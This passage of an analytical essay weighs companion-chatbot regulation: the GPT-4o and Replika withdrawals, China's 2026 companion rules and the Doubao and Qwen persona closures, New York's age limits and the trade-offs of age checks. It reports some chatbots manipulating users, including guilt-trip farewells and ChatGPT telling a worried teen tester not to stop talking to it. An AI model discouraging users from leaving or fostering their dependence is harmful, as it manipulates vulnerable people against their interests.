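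In a similar debate about life support, many medical ethicists hold that stopping a treatment is no worse in itself than never starting it, even though it feels worse. If doctors couldn't switch off a ventilator once it was on, they might hesitate to try it on patients it could save. Companies might likewise hesitate to try a promising feature if they could never withdraw it. But doctors usually stop a treatment because it no longer helps or the patient refuses it, whereas Luka withdrew something that its users wanted and believed was helping them.

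The strongest reason to treat Nadia differently from her colleague is that the company may have led her to rely on Tom. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposes a principle for such cases. Suppose I have deliberately or carelessly led you to expect that I will do something, and I have good reason to think you will suffer a significant loss if I don't. I must then take reasonable steps to prevent that loss. I could warn you in time, compensate you, or do what you expected.

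Luka encouraged such expectations. It advertised Replika as "Always here to listen and talk" and sold lifetime subscriptions for about $300. According to The Decoder, users collected advertisements promising erotic content and said these had drawn them in. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) mentions a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission alleging that Replika had lured people into dependence through misleading claims.

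The case against OpenAI is weaker, because ChatGPT is a general assistant and many people got attached to it without being invited to. But Altman had posted the word "her" when GPT-4o launched, an apparent reference to the film. According to the press release, he also promised plenty of notice before any future retirement after the August protest, and said in October that there were no plans to retire GPT-4o. The October statement was not a promise to keep the model, but it is hard to see how fifteen days' notice fulfilled the earlier promise.

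A company can reply that its terms of service allow it to change or end the product. Those terms may make the change lawful, but they are weaker evidence that users had no reason to expect continuity, because users see the slogan but rarely read the terms. A prominent warning at sign-up would be a stronger defense, since Nadia would then have known the risk when she came to rely on Tom. Even so, a company that later sees her talk to Tom for 70 hours a month has good reason to think she will suffer if he vanishes overnight.

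A company still does not have to run a harmful product forever. An old model costs money to run and may be worse at recognising a crisis. If attachment created a permanent duty, that duty would be strongest for the products that made people most dependent, which is absurd. Scanlon's principle avoids this result because it requires only reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning or practical help may be enough. Doctors face a similar problem with patients who depend on sedatives. Stopping the drug may be right, but stopping it overnight is dangerous, so they reduce the dose slowly.

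### How to end a companion

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 cases since 2023 in which a company changed or ended a companion that people were using. Companies gave adequate notice in only 10 cases, and practical help, such as a refund or a way to save conversations, in only 8. Inflection let people export their conversations with its assistant, Pi. The company behind Soulmate announced the app's closure about a week ahead but offered no such help.

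For 19 of the cases, the researchers compared the language in related Reddit communities before and after the change. Signs of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief all rose at once. Several of these reactions were worse when the change removed something the relationship depended on, or when the company gave no practical help. The researchers don't highlight lack of notice as a factor, though a study of 19 events could easily miss its effect. Do and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an immersive conversation with an AI ended, especially if they were more attached.

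| Measure | What it offers users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Time to say goodbye and arrange other support | Keeps a harmful feature running for longer |
| Gradual change | Time to adjust | The companion may seem to fade into a stranger |
| Exportable history | A record to keep, and material for rebuilding the companion elsewhere | Another model may not sound the same |
| Continued access for existing users | The companion itself | Cost, and any harm continues |

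Gradual change is the least attractive of these options if it means altering a companion's personality a little at a time. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, found that users already worried about small personality shifts between updates. Reducing the hours of access in stages, without changing the character, would be closer to how doctors taper patients off sedatives.

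Exports are cheap to provide and respectful, but they help some people much more than others. *My Boyfriend is AI* found that some users had moved their companions to newer models, while others thought this was almost impossible. A user in Lai's study wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some people tried to rebuild GPT-4o using the version still available to developers. The movement also wanted OpenAI to publish the model so that anyone could run it. That would give users the most security, but OpenAI could never recall the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

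Continued access does the most to prevent the loss, and a company can limit it to existing users, as Luka did when it gave them their companions back. New customers lost only an option. But restoring a companion for a while may prolong the distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), by Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, analyzed posts from five Reddit communities and found that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to undo it. People who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, perhaps because they were readier to leave. A company could apply this by letting users choose the date of their last conversation within the notice period.

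If OpenAI's stated reasons for removing GPT-4o were the real ones, it had no urgent need to do so on 13 February. It could have given paying users several more months with the model, a fixed end date and an easy way to save their conversations. OpenAI could argue that users had in effect had six months' notice, since the August removal had shown them that GPT-4o would not last, but the company had also given them reason to hope that it would stay.

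A serious danger would justify moving faster. If a company discovers that its companion chatbot is encouraging suicide, it should stop that behaviour the same day, even if it has to take the chatbot offline. It can still tell users why, let them keep their conversations and put them in touch with a person who can help.

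## China's rule on emotional dependence and the closure of custom companions

In July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba removed the characters that users had created on Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest AI assistants, just as the country's first rule on companion chatbots took effect. Some users had talked with their characters daily for two years. Both the government and the companies contributed to the loss, so the case is relevant to which of them should have the authority to restrict chatbot features.

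### What the rule requires

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services on 10 April 2026. The rule took effect on 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text (2026), it covers AI services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the Chinese public sustained emotional interaction. Nadia's companion Tom would count. Customer service, question answering, office work, education and research are exempt unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. The text doesn't define "sustained", so it is unclear whether a language tutor counts if a student tells it about her day every evening.

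The table sorts the main duties towards adult users.

| Duty | Type | Paternalistic towards a competent adult? |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the user is talking to an AI | Disclosure | No |
| Remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use | Disclosure | Slightly, if they already know |
| Show a pop-up about AI when a user seems over-dependent | Disclosure | Slightly, and the company has to watch for the signs |
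| Stop at once when a user asks to leave | Design restriction | No, it protects the user's own decision |
| Don't manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm them | Design restriction | No |
| Don't cater to users excessively and induce dependence | Design restriction | Possibly, if the user wants to be catered to |
| Don't make replacing social interaction a goal of the service | Design restriction | Yes, if the user wants a replacement |

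The ban on inducing dependence is hard to interpret. The English summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) joins three things with "and": excessive catering, inducing dependence or addiction, and damage to the user's real relationships. If a company breaks the rule only by doing all three, a companion that leaves its user's friendships intact is lawful, however attached the user becomes. If any one is enough, an affectionate chatbot is always at risk of breaking the rule. On either reading, adults may still have virtual partners, because the Measures forbid virtual partners and relatives only for minors.

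Companies must also intervene when a user clearly threatens suicide, and notify a guardian or emergency contact. This is soft paternalism if the crisis has impaired the user's judgment. But users must provide information such as an emergency contact when they register, whereas OpenAI lets adults decide whether to name a trusted contact.

A company must carry out a safety assessment before it launches a companion service, after a major change, and when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The company submits the assessment to the provincial regulator, and app stores must check it before they list the app. The assessment covers how long people use the service and how the company handles crises. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that it has no separate heading for dependence.

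If no other law sets a penalty, the fine for a serious violation, or for refusing to correct one, is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (at most about $30,000).

### What changed from the draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published a draft of the rule on 27 December and invited comments for about a month. The final version is more lenient than the draft for adults and stricter for minors.

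| | Draft, December 2025 | Final version, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction with a human-like AI | Sustained emotional interaction, with exemptions |
| After two hours | Prompt the user to pause | Remind the user to watch the time |
| Signs of addiction | Take necessary measures to intervene | Show a prominent reminder |
| User threatens suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The company provides help or takes other necessary measures |
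| Older users | No simulated relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| Minors | Companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

For adults, the regulator replaced several interventions with disclosure. The most significant change is for older users. The final text allows a mentally sharp 80-year-old widow to talk to a simulation of her husband. The draft would have prohibited this because of her age alone, which is hard paternalism.

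The narrower scope addressed a concern about the draft. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had written that the burden of the rules would depend heavily on whether they covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The exemptions settle the clearest cases, but the Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) still find the definitions unclear and propose a general definition with a list of examples.

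### What the companies closed

Tencent's assistant Yuanbao was the first to close its personas. It announced the closure in mid-June and completed it by the end of the month. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Doubao and Qwen followed with notices in early July. Doubao told users on the night of Friday 3 July that their personas would go offline on 15 July because of "product function adjustments". Qwen's notice came the next morning and gave users six days before it disabled human-like and user-made personas, with the rest to follow on 15 July.

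Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million. These figures include all of each app's users, many of whom have probably never created a persona.

Doubao let users view their old conversations until 15 October and directed them to Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app. Users could transfer some of a persona's data, but not its memory of their conversations, according to the Economic Observer's *Your Chat Companion Is About to Go Offline* (2026). They also could not export all their messages at once, so one woman with tens of thousands would have had to scroll through them and tick each one she wanted to keep. Qwen users lost all access to their conversations when the service closed.

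The Paper's *A Red Exclamation Mark After Sending "Grandpa"* (2026) describes Luo Mengmeng, who had recreated her dead grandfather on Doubao and paid someone to copy his voice from old recordings. She stayed away from the chatbot on its last evening because she dreaded the end. After midnight she typed "Grandpa", and a red exclamation mark appeared with a notice that she could no longer send messages.

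Some of the bereaved seem to have understood well what they were talking to. Ms Liu, whose boyfriend had died in June, told the Yangtse Evening Post's Ziniu News (2026) that she opened the chat only when she missed him badly. She said it couldn't replace him and compared it to a painkiller. Her account gives no reason to think her choice was involuntary, although grief can distort judgment and a few interviews can't show how most users felt.

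Some parents were relieved by the closures because their small children had been using companions heavily, according to Just Security. Ma and Zhang (2026) report in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that some users of the social network Weibo mourned long companionships, while others saw the closures as a sensible business decision.

### Did the rule require the closures?

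The Measures didn't require companies to take companions away from adults. ByteDance still offered them on Maoxiang, and MiniMax, which runs the rival app Xingye, told the Economic Observer that it planned no major changes. The case of Luo's grandfather is especially clear, because the regulator had considered banning simulated relatives for older people but dropped the idea.

The companies also removed personas that the rule probably exempts. The closed features included characters for language practice and for writing scenes, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026).

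A ByteDance employee told the Economic Observer that the Measures were the direct cause of the closure, and explained why exempt personas were closed too. Users had created a vast number of characters for many purposes, and some had trained a speaking-practice partner to be their lover. The company could not tell from a persona's label what kind of relationship a user would develop with it. If an assistant hosted a million personas and its reviewers classified 99.9% of them correctly, they would still misclassify a thousand, and one of those could be a virtual boyfriend talking to a 14-year-old. Closing every persona avoids that risk, but users bear most of the burden.

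The fines are too small to explain such caution. Maoxiang has earned more than $22 million from purchases on iPhones alone, over 700 times the maximum fine. A large company has more to fear from the regulators' powers to make it suspend new registrations and, in serious cases, stop the service. A problem with one persona might then disrupt an assistant that hundreds of millions of people use for other things. He Qianggao, a lawyer quoted in the same article, calls separate apps the cleanest solution because general assistants and companions have to meet different standards.

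An industry insider gave Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) a more mundane explanation, that the companies hadn't finished the required safety assessments. If so, some closures might have been temporary. One analyst suggested to Ma and Zhang that the companies also wanted to spend less on features with little commercial future, and the Economic Observer reports that voice and images had made free companion chats much more expensive to run.

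The deadline explains the timing of the closures, and the vague wording helps explain their extent. Outsiders cannot tell how much the companies would have closed anyway for commercial reasons. But the companies were largely responsible for the short notice. They had known the final text for nearly three months, and gave their users between six days and about two weeks. The Measures were meant to protect attached users, but did little to stop companies from cutting them off abruptly, because they require advance notice of a closure where possible but set no minimum period.

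### A public rule or a company's decision

OpenAI decided on its own to shelve its erotic mode and retire GPT-4o. China's regulator claims government authority over every company that offers such a service to the public.

| | China's Measures | Decisions by OpenAI, ByteDance and Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | A published draft, a final text and an official explanation | Whatever the company chooses to announce |
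| Expertise | Regulators can compare assessments from many companies | Each company knows its own product and users best |
| Accountability | Officials answer to the state, and voters can't remove them | Managers answer to owners, and customers can leave |
| Consistency | One text for all, unevenly applied | Each company sets its own policy and can change it |
| Appeal | Users can complain to the company, which must reply | Users depend on the company's own procedures |

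The public process was more open about reasons than Doubao was. People could read the draft, object to it and see which parts changed. Doubao's users were told only of "product function adjustments", a phrase too vague to dispute. If the company closed the personas because of the Measures, as its employee said, it could have told users that but chose not to.

A regulator's broad reach is also a danger. The article that forbids inducing dependence also forbids content that violates "socialist core values" or spreads "historical nihilism", a term Chinese officials use for accounts of history that challenge the Communist Party's. Companies must therefore satisfy the same regulator about both the affection their chatbots show and the politics they express. Someone who trusts officials to stop chatbots from guilt-tripping users may still have good reason not to trust them with so much discretion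 over private conversations. An elected legislature with independent courts would be better suited to make such rules, though it could still be wrong about companions. Its mistakes would also be harder to escape than a company's, since a user who dislikes OpenAI's policy can switch to a rival.

Luo fared worst in her ability to appeal. The Measures require companies to set up a complaints channel and publish deadlines for replying, which is more than most users get elsewhere. But if she asks for her grandfather chatbot back, Doubao can say that it has discontinued the feature, and the regulator can say that it never told Doubao to do so. The company made the decision, but the state's rule shaped it, so she has nobody to persuade. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing examples of lawful companions for adults and requiring any company that closes one because of the rule to say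 so. Users could then at least ask the regulator whether the company had misread the rule.

### The competitive argument and the liberal objection

A general rule can also solve a problem that individual companies can't. If three companion apps all use guilt trips to keep people chatting and one stops, its users leave sooner and it earns less from advertising, while its rivals lose nothing. Each company may therefore continue even if all three would prefer to stop. A rule that binds all three removes this disadvantage, and they have to compete on something else. Chen Liang, a law school dean in Chongqing, similarly predicts in Beijing Review's *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) that the Measures will move companies away from maximising engagement.

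The argument works only if the rule binds every company in practice. Just Security found that smaller apps kept running while the largest companies closed their personas almost overnight, so restraint still put a company at a disadvantage. The Measures also protect only the public in China. One technology executive told the Economic Observer that his company would sell plain tools at home and emotional companionship abroad. PolyBuzz, which the newspaper describes as a Chinese success overseas, had the highest rate of manipulative farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, and the rule doesn't protect its foreign users.

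The argument is also stronger for some duties than for others. Users are worse off when companies use guilt trips to compete, so stopping all companies from doing this is a gain. But many users benefit when companies compete by making a companion funnier or better at remembering birthdays, and it is much less obvious that anyone should stop that.

Liberals object that a state has no business deciding which relationships are good for adults. Quong argues that governments shouldn't base their policies on disputed ideas about what makes a life go well. One such dispute is over the value of friendship with a chatbot. An official who decides that Nadia would do better to have breakfast with colleagues than to talk to Tom is ranking her relationships for her. The Measures also rank relationships, because they forbid services from aiming to replace social interaction, and they encourage companionship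 for older people while warning against dependence.

A defender can reply that the Measures restrict companies and leave Nadia free to talk to Tom all day, with a reminder every two hours. This is a good reply for the rules on manipulation and exit, which protect whatever relationships people choose for themselves, but it doesn't work for the rule on replacing social interaction. A recluse may want such a replacement, and a company that openly builds him one is giving him what he asked for. Overruling him would be hard paternalism, which requires evidence of serious harm.

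### Loneliness and where the users went

Removing a companion might also leave people lonelier, at least for a while, because making friends takes time. The Economic Observer interviewed a secondary-school student with a leg condition whose classmates had mocked her. Her one basic instruction to her chatbot character was never to look down on her. She may well be a minor, which could justify a stricter rule for her, but closing the character didn't address how her classmates treated her.

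Beijing Review cites a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users, which found that companions can ease loneliness but linked long-term use to more anxiety and depression. As with the MIT trial's heavy users, it is unclear whether the chatbots caused the distress. Even if they did, the spikes in grief that Do and colleagues recorded suggest that ending a companion suddenly could also do harm.

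Nobody seems to have tracked the displaced users or measured their loneliness since July. The research firm QuestMobile's totals for whole apps are only indirect evidence. The first-half figures come from Sanyan Caijing's *Doubao Passes 380 Million Monthly Users* (2026), and the September figures come from DoNews' report on QuestMobile's third-quarter data (2026).

| Monthly users | First half of 2026 | September 2026 |
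|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 382 million | 419 million |
| Qwen | 167 million | 158 million |
| DeepSeek | 130 million | 123 million |

Doubao grew after closing its personas. Qwen shrank by about 5%, but so did DeepSeek, which was not among the apps reported to have closed theirs. According to ifeng Tech's *Hongguo Overtakes Doubao* (2026), however, Doubao's users opened the app 6.1% less often in September than in the previous period and spent 7.8% less time on it, while DeepSeek's users opened their app more often and spent more time on it. The loss of companions might explain some of this drop in use, but the end of the school holidays or a rival's new feature might too.

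There is little sign that users moved to Maoxiang in large numbers. The app has had between one and two million monthly users for most of its life, according to DT Business Observer's *ByteDance's Least Noticed App* (2026). If 1% of Doubao's users had moved there, its audience would have roughly tripled. TMTPost (2026) reports that smaller companion apps were competing for these users within days, and many may have gone to those. Others may have stopped, or asked an ordinary assistant to play the same character.

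Those who tried Maoxiang found a more commercial product. One former Doubao user gave up because her "energy" in the app ran out after 15 to 20 minutes. She could then wait, watch an advertisement or subscribe for 25 yuan a month. Maoxiang also sells top-ups for one yuan each, and DT Business Observer describes users who had spent over a thousand yuan almost without noticing. It attributes their loyalty partly to the time and money they have already put into their characters. For users who switched from Doubao, a rule against inducing dependence may have replaced a free companion with one whose maker earns more the longer they stay.

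Smaller companies are also more likely to fail. *When an AI Companion Company Dies* (ifanr, 2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, when it still had about 12 million monthly users. People who moved to a small app in July could lose their companion a second time if that app fails, even if no regulator acts.

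## Age limits and their cost to adults

Most opponents of paternalism, including Mill, don't object to protecting children from their own choices. Feinberg argues that many of those choices aren't voluntary enough to deserve full respect, because a nine-year-old can't weigh consequences as an adult can. Children also have an interest in keeping their options open until they are ready to choose. Parents protect that interest when they stop a 12-year-old from spending every evening with a chatbot girlfriend.

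Seventeen-year-olds are a harder case. Many of them reason about as well as adults when they are calm, and nobody suddenly becomes competent at 18. But a company can't assess each user's maturity without examining everyone intrusively, so laws rely on a fixed age, which can produce odd results. A 17-year-old in New York can legally consent to sex, but from January 2027 a chatbot there won't be allowed to give her its personal opinion of a film.

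Age limits also affect adults, because a company has to work out who is a child and will sometimes mistake an adult for one. Restricting those adults isn't paternalism towards them, since the aim is to protect children, but it still needs a justification that takes their loss into account.

### What New York restricts

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that chatbots may not have when they talk to under-18s. The table groups these features and adds what an adult using the restricted version might miss.

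| Group | What the law forbids | What an adult might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human manner | Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has feelings, even as a fictional character; misleading minors about its being a machine | Role-play, including a practice job interview |
| Relationship | Implying a personal or professional relationship; personal opinions and emotional appeals; flattery; unprompted questions about feelings; other simulated companionship that the attorney general specifies | A companion, or a chatbot that asks how the day went |
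| Memory | Using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | A chatbot that remembers a diagnosis or a family quarrel |
| Dangerous influence | Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation; putting engagement ahead of safety | Very little |
| Sex | Sexually explicit material | Erotic fiction and role-play |

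The law covers almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as to Replika. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft covered homework tools and coding assistants. The final text exempts systems for customer service or a business's internal use, and research or technical tools that can't discuss anything else. A general assistant that helps with homework is still covered.

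Some of the wording is vague. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, asking where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The memory rule could also harm the people it is meant to protect. If a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been making herself sick after meals, the rule, read literally, stops the chatbot from taking that into account on Tuesday.

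The most important provision for adults is the default, which bars a company from offering any of the twelve features to a New York user until it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. The company may accept a user's word that they are under 18, but it must verify a claim to be an adult. If Nadia, the night nurse, lives in New York, Tom may not act as her friend or remember yesterday's shift until she passes an age check.

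### Companies' own limits, and other governments' plans

Character.AI restricted minors more than New York did. In late October 2025, after lawsuits over harm to teenagers, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours a day and then reduced the limit. Adults kept access to open-ended chat unless the company's age checks mistook them for minors.

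OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT but changed how it behaves with them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026) says the teen version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Users get this version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. Everyone else gets the adult version without having to prove their age.

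That is convenient for adults, but it seems to let many children through. In October, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media published *ChatGPT for Teens*, which rates the product an unacceptable risk based on a test with more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch. ChatGPT consistently refused romantic and sexual role-play on teen accounts. But it still talked like a friend, and it told a tester whose friends were worried about how much the tester chatted with it, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It treated 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds alike.

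Testers also registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then sent about 1,000 messages over a week as young teenagers, mentioning middle school, puberty and summer camp. ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even after they said they were 13 and it acknowledged this in its replies. A few new accounts can't show how often the software misses real children, whose habits may reveal their age over months. But missing an age that the user has stated is a serious failure, and in New York such a statement might count as the "actual knowledge" that makes a user a minor under the law.

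Common Sense Media recommends that companies treat every user as a minor until they verify that the user is an adult. New York takes the same approach. Requiring adults to prove their age closes the gap that the testers found.

In September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act to protect minors. The act includes a test of whether features are likely to create emotional dependencies. Unlike New York's list, this test could exempt a chatbot that only has opinions about films, and it could cover new features that legislators did not anticipate. But it is harder to apply, since the warmest chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial were not the ones that people grew most attached to.

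Australia's online safety codes, in force since March 2026, focus on content. They require companion chatbots to keep under-18s away from sexual material and the promotion of self-harm. The British government consulted in 2026 on whether to restrict children's use of chatbots. China's rule bars chatbots from acting as minors' virtual partners or relatives.

### How age checks work

*New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a guide by the law firm ZwillGen, describes three kinds of age check. Age estimation guesses a user's age from a physical or behavioural trait, such as their face in a selfie. Age inference draws a conclusion from other records. Vielkind's *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (2026) explains that a company can look up where someone has used an email address, because a person who has given it to a mortgage lender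 is probably an adult. Age verification relies on an official document or record.

According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT for Teens is live*, ChatGPT's age prediction considers the topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active, how they use their account and how long they have had it. An adult mistaken for a minor can correct the error by sending a selfie, an identity document or both to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age.

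Any age check can mistake a minor for an adult (a false accept) or an adult for a minor (a false reject). Rescorla and Cooper (2025), in *Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) Comments*, explain why reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Even the best face-scanning software in a US government evaluation had a more than 25% chance of judging a 17-year-old to be 18 or over. To avoid this, many systems admit only people who look at least, say, 21, which keeps out more 17-year-olds but also more adults, such as 19-year-olds.

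The table shows the evidence Rescorla and Cooper collected on false rejects among young adults.

| Check | Young adults who fail it |
|---|---|
| Selfie (Yoti, in an Australian trial) | 53% at age 18, 50% at 19, 32% at 20, 11% at 21, none from 22 |
| Email address (Verifymy's own figures) | 11% of men and 18% of women aged 18 to 24; about a quarter of both at 25 to 29 |
| Government photo ID (US survey of who lacks one) | 15% at 18 to 19, 4% at 20 to 24, 5% at 25 to 29 |

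Offering several age checks helps a great deal. Only about 1% of 19-year-olds would fail all three if the failures were independent, but they probably aren't. A 19-year-old who doesn't drive and lives with her parents may have neither a licence nor an email address on file with a lender or power company, so whether she passes depends on how old she looks.

The approved methods for New York's chatbot law come from the rules for an earlier social media law, the SAFE for Kids Act. Those rules take effect on 25 January 2027, and until then companies may use any reasonable method that meets a few conditions. The rules limit false accepts, where a child is classified as an adult, to 1% for children aged 8 to 13 and 15% for 17-year-olds. Winecoff (2026) points out in *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice, What Can Policymakers Learn* that the rules set no such limit on false rejects, where an adult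 is classified as a child. Companies must measure false rejects and let users appeal, and they may presume that a user is an adult if every check is inconclusive and no other evidence suggests the user is a child. But a method that confidently classifies a third of 20-year-olds as children could still meet the standard.

### How many adults end up in the restricted version

OpenAI has not said how often it mistakes adults for minors, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot has a million users in New York, of whom 900,000 are adults and 100,000 are minors. The company could run its age prediction leniently, so that it flags 5% of adults and misses 10% of minors, or strictly, so that it flags 15% of adults and misses 4% of minors. Or it could do as the new law requires and restrict everyone until they pass an age check that wrongly admits 4% of minors. Suppose also that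 in each case one in five restricted adults remains restricted for good, because they fail the check, distrust it or don't bother to take it.

| | Lenient prediction | Strict prediction | Everyone restricted until checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults restricted at first | 45,000 | 135,000 | 900,000 |
| Adults who stay restricted | 9,000 | 27,000 | 180,000 |
| Minors in the adult version | 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

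Even with the lenient setting, which correctly identifies 95% of adults, adults make up a third of users in the restricted version because they outnumber minors nine to one. The strict setting keeps another 6,000 minors out of the adult version but initially restricts another 90,000 adults, or 15 for each minor. Whether that is justified depends on what the minors would encounter in the adult version and what the adults lose. It would be justified if the minors were at real risk of suicide and the adults lost an afternoon of flirting, but not if the versions differed only in whether the chatbot had a favourite colour.

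Restricting everyone affects far more adults than even strict prediction does, and in this example it protects no more minors. In practice it might protect more, because prediction software may do much worse than these figures, as it did with Common Sense Media's testers. Some of the 180,000 adults would never notice the restrictions, because they only use the chatbot for tasks like spreadsheets. The restrictions burden adults who want a restricted feature and can't or won't prove their age.

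### Privacy and free speech

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objects that a company can't screen out minors without checking every user. These checks raise greater privacy concerns for companion chatbots than for most products. Someone who shows her passport to buy wine reveals only that she buys wine, but a leak that linked passports to companion accounts could reveal that she has been confiding in a chatbot about her marriage. Some people may object even more to age prediction, which analyses their conversations instead of requiring a passport.

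New York's law requires companies to offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that either needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies may use the information only for the age check and must delete it immediately afterward. Persona says it deletes documents within seven days, which may be too slow for New York. Zero-knowledge proofs may be a better solution. This cryptographic technique lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing their identity or exact age. Rescorla and Cooper want New York to require these proofs once phones widely support them.

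The free-speech objection is that adults shouldn't have to prove anything to the state's satisfaction before reading or hearing something lawful. People who fear exposure may give up the conversation rather than provide proof. Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*, reports that NetChoice has challenged the SAFE for Kids Act under the First Amendment. That lawsuit doesn't target the chatbot law, but it could remove the rules the chatbot law relies on. Companies would then have to keep using a reasonable method of their own to check users' ages.

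Defenders of age checks can cite the US Supreme Court, which in 2025 upheld a Texas law requiring them on websites with a large share of sexual material. The court considered the burden on adults incidental to the legitimate aim of keeping such material from children. This precedent supports New York's restriction on explicit content. It gives much less support to checking an adult's age before a chatbot may offer an opinion or play a detective in a story, since opinions and detective stories are not generally considered harmful to children. New York would have to argue that they become harmful to minors when a chatbot uses them to simulate a relationship.

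### A restrictive default with an easy way out

The best reply to all these objections is that a restrictive default burdens adults little if they can easily turn it off. An adult who spends two minutes once on a selfie to verify their age, and then has the full chatbot for years, loses very little compared with a child who might otherwise form a harmful attachment. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, proposed a version of this for social media. Platforms would switch addictive feeds off for everybody and check a user's age only when that user asked to switch them on, so people who didn't want the feeds would never have to hand over data for an age check.

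This works well for a feature that people can do without and know that they want, such as erotic role-play. It works less well for New York's full list, which includes memory and a friendly manner. Those are part of how people use an ordinary assistant, so most adults would have a reason to take the age check. A shorter list for users of unknown age, limited to sexual content and simulated romance, would restrict adults much less. The full list could still apply to anyone the company knows to be a minor.

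Regaining access after being wrongly classed as a minor also has to be easy for the adults who need it most. Suppose a woman's only companion is a chatbot, the software estimates from her face that she is 17, and she has no current ID. She has more at stake than someone who can pass the age check in seconds. She should be able to appeal to a person and get an answer within days, and her companion's memories should still be there when she returns.

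Companies have little financial reason to provide this. New York can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, while an adult who gives up and cancels a $20 monthly subscription costs the company $240 a year. The cheapest response may be to give every New Yorker the restricted version, much as ByteDance closed all of Doubao's personas instead of sorting the lawful ones from the rest. Rescorla and Cooper propose a legal limit on the share of adults who fail every check a company offers. This would make companies answerable for wrongly excluding adults as well as for wrongly admitting children. But a company could still drop the features for everyone, because no law requires it to offer them.

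## Comparing warnings, defaults and removal

Giving every adult the restricted version of a chatbot, as some companies may do in New York, is the strictest way to protect users. The table lists the options from mildest to strictest, using a companion chatbot's romantic mode as the example.

| Measure | Example | What it asks of the user | What it assumes about the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A notice about the known risks | To read it | Users choose freely once they know the facts |
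| Usage prompt | A break reminder after two hours | To stop and think | Users lose track of time but can decide when reminded |
| Self-set limit | One hour a day, chosen by the user | To plan ahead | Users can foresee their moments of weakness |
| Protective default | Romance stays off until the user turns it on | To change a setting | People who want the feature will say so |
| Friction | A day's wait before romance starts | To wait | A lasting wish is more voluntary than an impulse |
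| Triggered limit | Shorter sessions for users who seem dependent | To accept monitoring | Signs of dependence show that the choice is no longer voluntary |
| Removal for all | No romantic mode | To do without, or go elsewhere | The company can't tell voluntary choices from others, or would overrule both |

This order of strictness is only rough. A default that users can change in two taps is mild, but the same default five menus deep may be stricter than a one-day waiting period. A limit that users set for themselves can restrict them more than either.

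Friction, such as a one-day wait, comes closest to Feinberg's soft paternalism because it delays the choice only long enough to show whether the user's wish is lasting or an impulse from one lonely evening. But if she has to wait again every week, the company already knows what she wants, and the wait only discourages her.

### A test for asymmetric paternalism

Colin Camerer and colleagues propose a way to weigh help for some people against costs to others in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003). They call a measure asymmetrically paternalistic if it does a lot for people who would otherwise make a mistake and costs everyone else little or nothing. A measure passes their test if:

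pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0

| Term | Meaning for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| p | Share of users who would make a mistake without the measure |
| B | Average net benefit of the measure to each of those users |
| 1 − p | Share of users who would choose well anyway |
| C | Average cost of the measure to each of those users |
| I | Cost of putting the measure into practice, per user |
| ΔΠ | Change in companies' profits, per user (negative if profits fall) |

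In this invented example, a companion app has a romantic mode, and 5% of its users would be better off without the mode. The developer could remove it or switch it off by default. B and C are measured in made-up points of well-being, and I and ΔΠ are zero.

| | B | C | Calculation | Result |
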